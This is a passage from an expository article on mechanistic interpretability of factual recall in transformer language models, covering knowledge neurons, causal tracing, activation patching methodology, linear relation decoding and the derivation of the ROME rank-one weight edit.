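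The best evidence that the labels are meaningful is an intervention. The team spent less than five minutes searching by hand for values that favored words like "safe" and "thank", then set the coefficients of ten of them high. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw abuse from GPT-2, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. When a toxicity classifier chose the ten values instead, the share fell only to 52.7%, so the effect depended heavily on the choice of values.

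A value vector that favors words for drinks can help a model complete a sentence about a café, but it doesn't record what any particular person drinks. Concepts like this help express facts rather than store them. To find where a model stores facts, researchers have to start with specific ones.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that raise the probability of the right answer for a given fact. They called these knowledge neurons. They studied BERT-base, a 12-layer version of the blank-filling model BERT, with 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer. Their data covered 27,738 facts, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), across 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 phrasings per relation.

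To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps. At each step they measured how quickly the probability of the right answer responded, and then they added up the results. In the exact version, with w̄ for the neuron's normal activation and P for the probability of the right answer:

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(α w̄) dα

Measuring a neuron's effect only at its normal activation level could miss a neuron whose effect had already leveled off. Some high-scoring neurons presumably respond to a particular wording rather than to the fact, so the team kept only neurons that scored well on most phrasings of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

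Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. For comparison neurons, chosen only by how active they were, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling lowered it by 1.27%.

The figure of about four neurons per fact, which many readers took away, depends heavily on the method. The team adjusted their cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The method also partly guarantees the suppression result, because it selects neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals the probability with the neuron at its normal level minus the probability with the neuron at zero. Even so, a relative drop of 29% often leaves the answer in first place. For example, a probability of 0.60 would fall to about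 0.43.

In a more convincing test, the team collected new sentences from the Bing search engine and measured how active the knowledge neurons were on them. Average activation was 0.485 for sentences containing both the subject and the answer, 0.019 for sentences with only the subject, and −0.018 for random sentences. The neurons for Ireland's capital were highly active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but much less active on a sentence that named both places while praising Dublin as a destination, so they were responding to more than the two names appearing together.

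The team also tried to change facts by editing the neurons. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each knowledge neuron's value and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. That is a good result for changing about four neurons out of nearly 37,000, but if the fact were stored only in these neurons, the edit should have worked nearly every time.

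The neurons may also act too late to be where the fact is stored. Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, the position where BERT produces the answer. In GPT models, as described earlier, much of the information about a subject is already present at the subject's last token before attention carries it to the end. A neuron at the answer position might only amplify "Dublin" after the model has found it. Dai and colleagues left open whether a transformer can use its stored knowledge for reasoning.

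### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied this method to a rule of grammar rather than a fact about the world. English requires "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They ran the search on BERT with 1,000 pairs of sentences that test the rule, and it identified two neurons. It found one for all the combinations of a noun with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of those with "this" and 75% of those with "that".

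By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localized as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers. Turning off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both", which the search hadn't included. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron thus seems to follow which words occur together more closely than the grammatical rule.

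Suppressing the neurons also had little effect, changing the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

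The experiments support part of this. They show that the search doesn't separate facts from other kinds of content, and that the rest of the network can usually produce the same answer without the neurons the search finds. Whether a stored pattern counts as "knowledge" depends partly on how the word is defined. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts, which someone who sees the whole model as a store of patterns could accept. Their results also don't settle the question for ROME, which treats the whole weight matrix as the memory and doesn't require individual neurons to store individual facts.

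Researchers still use the method. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes a search for such neurons in models that process images as well as text.

### Fifteen hundred athletes

*Fact Finding*, a 2023 study by a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, is the most thorough attempt to explain a lookup neuron by neuron. It examined a single relation, which sport an athlete plays, in the open language model Pythia 2.8B. The data covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

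For athletes with two-token names, the team reduced the problem to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. The input to these layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The output gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered dataset. All of this came from the trained language model, without retraining.

The layers can't do this by adding up evidence from the two names separately. If they did, the scores would obey

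score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so at least one of the made-up names on the right would also have to get a high basketball score. To avoid this, the network has to detect when two particular names occur together. This is a logical AND, which a single neuron can compute. If "is Michael" and "is Jordan" are each 1 when true and 0 when false, f(is Michael + is Jordan − 1) is 1 only when both are true.

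The team's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each perform such ANDs on the raw names, working independently, and add everything the model knows about the person. It made definite predictions, and three of them failed:

- The five layers should work in parallel, without using each other's results. When the team cut the connections between them, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from the first of the five.
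- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and disabled the neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only pair with even a moderate correlation was the year of his NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics.
- The neurons that pass the sport on to later attention heads should perform the AND themselves. In the median case, the neuron's own nonlinearity supplied only about 23% of the effect, and the rest came from earlier layers.

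One neuron did look like an entry for a whole sport. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player 89.3% of the time. When the team replaced its output with its average output, the model's prediction error on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified a baseball signal that was already there, though it kept much of its accuracy without that signal. But in ordinary text it also responded to cricket, to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so a label based only on its reaction to athletes would have been too simple.

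The team then considered the hypothesis that early layers scramble each full name into a code unlike that of any other name, and later layers look up the code. Under the strict version, a probe should find nothing about the sport until the lookup begins. But the probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step at the baseball neuron's layer. The early layers also gave stronger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling wouldn't do. They did break up about 60% to 70% of the names' additive structure in most layers, so a looser version of the hypothesis may be right. The team admitted that the looser version was extremely hard to refute, and that they had mostly failed to work out how the five layers recall the sport.

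In a companion post, the team at Google DeepMind argued that this failure shouldn't be very surprising. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. When a task has no general rule, there are no useful intermediate concepts for a network to compute, and so none for a researcher to find. An image classifier, by contrast, can compute edges and shapes, which help it classify pictures it has never seen. Facts about athletes aren't completely arbitrary, since a surname gives some hint of the sport, but the model still relies mostly on memorization.

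The post also shows that calling a neuron a lookup table can be uninformative. For any finite list of inputs, one can record the neuron's output for each, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and get an exact table of its behavior on that list. This works for any neuron, even one that detects edges, so the table can't distinguish a network that memorizes from one that computes. Telling them apart requires testing the network on new inputs or finding useful intermediate results inside it.

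The athlete results are mixed evidence for the lookup account. The five layers together match a name to a sport, and that mapping is almost certainly memorized. But nobody could find the individual entries, and the layers build on one another's partial results. The facts must still be in the weights, and there is plenty of room for them, since *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to construct a feed-forward layer that stores facts as densely as information theory allows.

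### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

By then many researchers had decided that neurons were the wrong unit to study. A model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, which it can do by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. This would explain the baseball neuron's odd reactions. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each dictionary entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

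Both have the same form as a feed-forward layer, in which one matrix produces activations and another turns them into a weighted sum of vectors. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether the learned dictionaries are any easier to understand than the original neurons. They ran a standard set of tests on five language models. The figures below come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, with an untrained network as a control. Higher is better in the first three rows.

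| | Original neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a feature is active from a written summary of it | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Detecting properties such as sentiment from a few features | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Separating correlated properties such as gender and profession | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Splitting one simple concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

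The learned features lead slightly in the first two rows and by more in the third, although Ye and colleagues warn that the third test is unstable. The original neurons do best in the last row. When the team counted only the ten most active neurons at a time, the neurons' first score rose from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the sparse autoencoder's. They concluded that the new tools have only a limited advantage over reading the neurons directly.

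The last column suggests a less favorable reading. A network that has learned nothing scores 0.679 in the first row, so 0.710 for real neurons is only a small improvement, and 0.782 isn't a large one either. The team's human evaluation supports this reading. One of the researchers looked at 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each one most, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. In 2020, the graduate students had found a pattern for every key, but they were studying a much smaller model and needed only three similar texts out of 25 to count a pattern. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, though the earlier one made neurons look easier to interpret than they are.

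Ye and colleagues also compared the transcoder's features with the values of the layer it imitates. Only 3.2% of the features closely matched a value, and 66% resembled none. Some of the unmatched features still represented recognizable concepts. The team couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that the neurons mix together or learned features that the original layer doesn't use. Until someone can, a readable feature in a transcoder is weak evidence of what the model itself stores.

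## Restoring internal states to find where a fact is recalled

Reading individual neurons can suggest what a layer contains, but not which parts of the network a particular answer depends on. In February 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to look for those parts without having to interpret any neurons. Other researchers have since used many variants of the method, often called activation patching.

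### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing takes three forward passes:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The other words stay intact, so the prompt still asks for a city, but the network has lost most of its information about which building it concerns.
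3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites the damaged state at one position and one layer with the state from the clean run. The later layers then compute an answer from this mixture.

With P for the probability of the right answer, two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The names come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes through which a cause produces a result. Here the subject is the cause and the answer is the result. The indirect effect measures how much of the subject's influence can pass through the restored state.

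Hase and colleagues traced the Space Needle prompt this way. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and fell to 0.001 when they added noise to "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so the total effect was 0.922. They then restored the clean outputs of ten neighboring feed-forward layers at a time. If restoring them at "le" raised the probability to 0.5 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.499, or about 54% of the total. Covering all nine positions and all 28 layers of GPT-J takes 252 restored runs, which together show where restoring clean outputs brings "Seattle" back.

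A large indirect effect means that a state carries enough information to restore the answer in a network that has otherwise lost the subject. The state may still be unnecessary, because another one might carry the same information. Testing whether it is necessary requires removing information from an uncorrupted run.

### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, using ten noise samples for each. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

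Restoring a state helped in two places. One was the last position of the prompt, in the upper layers. This is unsurprising, since the network reads its answer from there, and restoring the very last state brings back the whole prediction. The other was the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. At layer 15, restoring a single vector raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% there, which would make the increase only 6.5 points.)

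The team then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time.

| What the team restored | Position | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One full state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| Ten feed-forward outputs, centered on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
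| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs, centered on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

Feed-forward layers thus matter most at the end of the subject's name, and attention matters most at the end of the prompt.

Restoring the state at layer 5, for example, might bring back the answer because later feed-forward layers process the clean state and add what they have stored about the subject, or because the state affects the answer some other way. Meng and colleagues tested this by freezing the feed-forward outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. So the early states help mainly because feed-forward layers process them, and in higher layers the results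 of that processing are already in the residual stream. This is better evidence for the role of feed-forward layers than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6, because it tests what happens when their outputs can't change.

The team saw a similar pattern in two smaller GPT-2 models, in GPT-J, and in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the subject's last token mattered more than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that a network with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name more quickly.

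### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that recall happens in a specific place, which they defined in three ways:

- it happens in feed-forward layers,
- these layers are in the middle of the network,
- and they do it while processing the subject's last token.

On this account, the properties that these layers recall accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies them to the last position. "Middle" is a loose term, since layer 17 of 48 is about a third of the way up, and other researchers call the same region "early".

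They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, which would make it reasonable to edit just one of them. They cited a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behavior. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for nearly the opposite point, that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Both could be right if only neighboring layers are interchangeable, but then the conjecture has much less support than it seems to.

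The hypothesis also goes beyond what tracing measures, because it is about what the weights store, and tracing only identifies states that carry useful information during a run. Restoring a state can bring back "Seattle" because the state already contains the city, or because it identifies the Space Needle well enough for later layers to find the city. The freezing test helps distinguish these cases on average, but it doesn't identify the weights that store a given fact. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results hardly predict which layer is best to edit.

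### Noise or a different subject

The method needs a lot of noise. Meng and colleagues used a standard deviation three times that of the model's own token vectors. Noise with the same spread as the vectors barely degraded the answer, leaving too little damage to repair. Their main pattern held under some other changes. For example, the subject's last token still stood out when they also corrupted the token after it, so its importance isn't due only to being the last corrupted token.

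But a network never encounters such noise in training, and it may malfunction in ways that have little to do with the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler corruption, replacing the subject with another of the same length. For example, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" and tested which restored states moved the answer from Rome back to Paris. They made 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts. Restoring feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly noticeable one with a replaced subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

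Zhang and Nanda found signs of malfunction in a different task, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the right name to the output. On normal sentences, these heads give "Mary" 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads behaved normally with the roles reversed. They then restored the outputs of the heads that influence where the copying heads attend. This fully recovered the original preference for "Mary" after the replacement, but only about half of it after the noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

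Zhang and Nanda don't call the earlier results illusory, and noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than adding noise did. Replacement also tests something narrower. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so the restored states only have to supply what differs between them. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark. The part of the peak that appears only with noise may therefore partly reflect general information about the subject rather than an artifact. Replacement is still the better test of where the model distinguishes Paris from Rome, and its results only weakly support a special group of middle layers.

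### Ten layers at once

Restoring ten layers together can also make recall look more concentrated than it is. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a group of layers in one run with restoring each layer in its own run and adding up the effects. With the original noise method, restoring groups of three, five and ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as adding up the separate effects. When they restored single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

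They suggest two explanations. The layers may cooperate, each contributing part of a result that none could produce alone. Or restoring them together may only keep damaged information from passing through that part of the network. Only the first would be a fact about recall, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Restoring layers in groups also distorts the results near the ends of the network. Hase and colleagues point out that with groups of ten, the effect plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below layer 1. The effect plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives it an advantage over layers 1 to 4. With smaller groups, the peaks for individual facts moved toward the first and last layers.

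### Probability or score

The choice of measure affects the third part of the hypothesis, that recall happens at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda also measured the difference between two scores before softmax, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". They divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the effects at the tokens in the middle of its name, so a ratio above 1 means that the last token mattered more.

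| | Measured by probability | Measured by score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and score differences as the measure, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. Softmax probably explains much of the gap between the columns. Raising an answer's score by 2, with the other scores unchanged, takes its probability from 0.001 to only 0.007, but from 0.30 to 0.76. Restoring a state that only partly recovers the answer's score therefore hardly changes the probability, and most of the effect is attributed to the state that raises the score far enough for the probability to increase sharply.

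Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that push against the correct answer. In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" has a probability of only 0.001 in the corrupted run, so a component that pushes against it can't lower that probability by more than 0.001, however strongly it acts. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend, where possible, measuring score differences rather than probability and replacing the subject rather than adding noise. They also advise restoring single layers before groups of layers, and corrupting different tokens to see whether the result changes.

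### Averages and individual facts

A map averaged over a thousand facts can show effects concentrated in a small range of layers even if few of the individual facts do. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, one at a time. Researchers had used averages to choose layers 4 to 9 for editing in this model, but many facts had their largest effects in other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The team called a trace concentrated if, apart from the strongest layer, at most three layers had at least half the maximum effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts met this definition.

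The same variation appears in the original data. When Meng and colleagues picked the best group of ten feed-forward layers to restore for each GPT-2 XL prompt, the probability of the right answer rose to 23.6% on average, close to the 27.0% for uncorrupted prompts. At the best location shared across prompts, the average was 15.0%. Part of this gap is expected, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than one chosen in advance. But some facts clearly didn't fit the pattern. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered.

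A few traces may show guessing rather than recall. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame". The title suggests France, and a model could guess a French place of death without having stored anything about her. In another case, the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that someone played the piano. Both completions counted as known facts because they were correct.

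### How attention selects the answer

Evidence besides causal tracing also supports the claim that feed-forward layers add information about the subject. In the 2023 study of recall described earlier, Geva and colleagues removed parts of the computation instead of adding noise. In GPT-2, removing early feed-forward layers reduced the share of subject-related words at the subject's last token by about 88% on average, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with Meng and colleagues on the type of layer and the token, but places much of the processing in earlier layers.

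Geva and colleagues found that attention does considerably more than copy the accumulated properties to the last position, which is the minor role the hypothesis gives it. For 68.2% of prompts, the word most favored by attention's output at the last position was the model's eventual answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. When they blocked attention to the subject, the 68.2% fell to 30.2%, and when they blocked attention to the other words instead, it fell to 31.5%. Attention therefore needs both the subject and the relation to find the answer.

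Attention did more than copy, since the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000th out of roughly 50,000 tokens, and attention moved it to first. The city is probably among the many things in the vector at "le", but something has to select it. The selection also depends on the earlier enrichment. When the team replaced the subject's vectors that attention reads with ones from early layers, before feed-forward layers had added much, attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

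The team also checked how often a head's own weights placed the answer among the ten strongest associations for one of the subject's tokens. They found such a head in 30.2% of successful selections in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and the heads that came up most often held hundreds each.

The check is approximate because it applies a head's weights to raw token vectors, while in a real run earlier layers have already changed those vectors. Blocking attention also has a weakness, since information may already have moved between positions at a lower layer. The team blocked several neighboring layers at a time to limit this, but couldn't rule it out.

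### Relations as linear maps

Between the enriched subject and the answer, the network still runs many layers, each with its own nonlinearities. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula could replace all of them. Let s be the subject's vector in a middle layer and o the vector from which the network reads its answer. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

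o ≈ W s + b

The same W and b have to work for every subject. If they turn Miles Davis into "trumpet", they should turn John Coltrane into "saxophone". Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, explain how the team found W without training anything. Near any example s₀, a smooth function F is approximately a straight line:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W (s − s₀)

Here F is everything the network does between s and o. W contains the derivatives of F, which measure how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. Rearranging the formula gives b = F(s₀) − W s₀. The team averaged W over a few examples of the relation and tested it on other subjects.

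The formula often gave the same answer as the full network. It did very well on some relations, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation, and poorly on others, such as a company and its chief executive. It also did worse when the team applied it to the subject's vector before the early layers had enriched that vector, which fits the account of Geva and colleagues.

A good approximation could still have nothing to do with how the network works, so the team used W to change the answer. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, they calculated how far to move his vector:

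change in s = W⁻¹ (o for guitar − o for trumpet)

Across their tests, this worked slightly better than replacing the subject's vector with that of someone who had the desired property, such as Cat Stevens for playing the guitar. As Kowshik and Feucht point out, this result is a good sign that W reads the relation the same way the model does.

Later work supports the linear account for some kinds of information. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Meta's Llama-7b, multiplying by the matrix worked nearly as well without b for relations between forms of a word. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of several language models and tested them on subjects that weren't in the probes' training data. They were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer comes first, 0.5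 when it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films. This was substantially better than always giving the most common answer, so the facts probably have a linear form inside the models. Unlike the Miles Davis test, though, it doesn't show that the models use them in that form.

Where the linear formula works, the last part of recall is simple. A fixed matrix applies the same operation to every subject, and can't test a condition or switch to another method if the first fails. Where the formula doesn't work, the model must be doing something nonlinear, but this needn't be reasoning. For example, the network might look up a company's chief executive in a later layer.

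### Several weak signals for one answer

*Summing Up the Facts* examined the last position more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, the same size of model that Google DeepMind used in its study of athletes. It found that four kinds of contribution combine to produce the answer.

Subject heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many answers that fit it. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance didn't drop on average, so these heads were hardly using the subject. Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation. The feed-forward layers at the last position of the prompt also raise the scores of many suitable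 answers, such as sports in general, without favoring the right one. At the end of the subject's name, feed-forward layers instead add facts about the subject.

The paper illustrates the principle with a network that has to classify numbers by whether they are divisible by 6. The network could memorize the answers. Alternatively, one part could add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. A positive total means yes. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 and 9, and −1.5 for 7. Neither part can do the task alone, and neither uses the other's result.

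The researchers suspect that training favors this arrangement because a few shallow mechanisms are easier to learn than one deep one. Errors also do little harm. A subject head can raise the score of "basketball" in answer to a question about countries, as long as the right country still ends up far enough ahead. A database that returned a player's sport when someone asked for his country would be broken, so if this is lookup, it is unusually imprecise.

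The account may also explain part of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A head that reads A and produces B need not work in the other direction. The paper describes this evidence as indirect and suggestive. Its dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten. There were also early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

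These results show a drawback of the measure Zhang and Nanda recommend, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome." The subtraction cancels out anything that raises the scores of all cities equally, as relation heads and the final feed-forward layers do. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage because it isolates the mechanism that chooses between two cities. But someone who used only this measure would never discover how the network raises the scores of cities in general.

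### Newer model families

Most of these experiments used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which have similar designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the comparison between attention and feed-forward layers across several families of models. It confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important for factual recall in GPT-based models. In models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, recall depended more on attention than on feed-forward layers.

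So the first part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis probably holds only for certain models, not for transformers in general. This matters a great deal for editing facts, but much less for the argument about reasoning, because a model that retrieves "Seattle" from the weights of its attention heads is still using lookup.

### Why several stages don't amount to deliberation

Recall takes several steps, but that doesn't by itself make it a chain of reasoning. A database also takes more than one step when it finds the row for the Space Needle and then reads the column for the city. The second step depends on the first, but both only retrieve what someone has already stored.

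*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes feature combination from feature recall. In feature combination, many inputs contribute to one output, as when a network combines "Michael" and "Jordan" to identify the player. In feature recall, one input brings up stored outputs, as when the player's identity brings up basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Recalling a fact can involve both, even within a single feed-forward layer.

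The difficulty is that one matrix multiplication can always be described either way. Each output is a combination of the inputs, and each input also brings up a row of stored weights. Beckmann therefore proposes a measurement. For an output k, take the largest weight leading to it and divide by the sum of all such weights, ignoring signs:

ratio = max |wᵢₖ| / Σ |wᵢₖ|

Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9, which suggests recall, while four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests combination. This measure is only a proposal so far. It has to use meaningful features rather than raw neurons, and finding those features is a problem in itself.

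The additive mechanism offers a better argument for deliberation, though it involves only a very limited kind of "forming and comparing possible answers". Several candidates are present at once, different components support them, and one wins. Relation heads raise the scores of Seattle and Denver because both are cities, other heads raise Seattle because it is associated with the Space Needle, and softmax compares the totals. As far as these experiments show, no part of the network computes a consequence of choosing Denver and uses it to reject Denver, as someone choosing a conference city does when they look up hotel prices for each candidate.

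Beckmann mentions a finding by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that early layers produce many guesses about the next token and later layers sort through them. A later layer could read an early guess from the residual stream and respond to it, so a transformer could in principle do some comparing within one pass. The recall studies don't exclude this, but they show that a model can name the Space Needle's city without such comparison, by adding up associations that training has already put in the weights.

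## Writing a new fact into the weights

Causal tracing changes a network's internal states during a single run but not its weights. To test whether feed-forward layers store facts, Meng and colleagues also changed the weights. Their method, ROME, alters one matrix in one layer of GPT-2 XL so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. They reasoned that if an inserted fact held up under rewording and left other facts unchanged, they must have understood how the model stores such facts. The edits worked very well in their own tests, but how much this reveals about storage depends on how the method gets its result.

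### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME edits W, the second of the layer's two matrices, and treats it as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. W maps the activations of all the layer's neurons to the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call the whole list of activations the key and the resulting vector the value, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value.

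Suppose the memory holds many pairs. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, W should satisfy

W K ≈ V

There are usually too many pairs for an exact fit, so the best W is the one that minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that this W must meet:

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

To add a new pair, with key k* and value v*, ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns v* exactly and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

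minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵ k* = v*

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, which here is a vector, Λ. The condition then becomes

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the old condition removes V. With C as shorthand for K Kᵀ, what remains is (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, or

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into Ŵ k* = v* gives the multiplier:

Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

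The numerator is the output the experimenter wants minus the current output. The update is the product of a column, Λ, and a row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL the column has 1,600 numbers and the row has 6,400. These 8,000 numbers describe the whole edit, but it generally changes all 10.2 million weights in the matrix a little, rather than replacing a single entry as an edit to a table would.

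Nobody knows which keys were stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys they recorded while running Wikipedia articles through the model. They sampled all kinds of tokens, not just names. C therefore describes the directions in which keys tend to point in ordinary text.

The derivation assumes that W was already the best possible memory for some set of pairs, but the same update follows without that assumption. It also minimizes ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖² under the same constraint, which means it changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text as little as possible. This holds for any matrix, including one in a network that calculates absolute values and stores no facts, so the algebra can't show that W stored facts before the edit.

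### An example in two dimensions

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is k* = (1, 0), and the new value is v* = (0, 2). The current output is (1, 0), so the edit has to add (−1, 2).

If C is also the identity, all directions count as equally common. Then C⁻¹k* = (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and Λ = (−1, 2). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1) and maps k* to (0, 2), as required.

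Another building in Seattle might have the similar key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Its output was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and is (0, 2) afterward. It has moved by (−0.6, 1.2), which is 0.6 of the change for the Space Needle, although nobody meant to edit it. In general, the output for a key k moves by

(v* − W k*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

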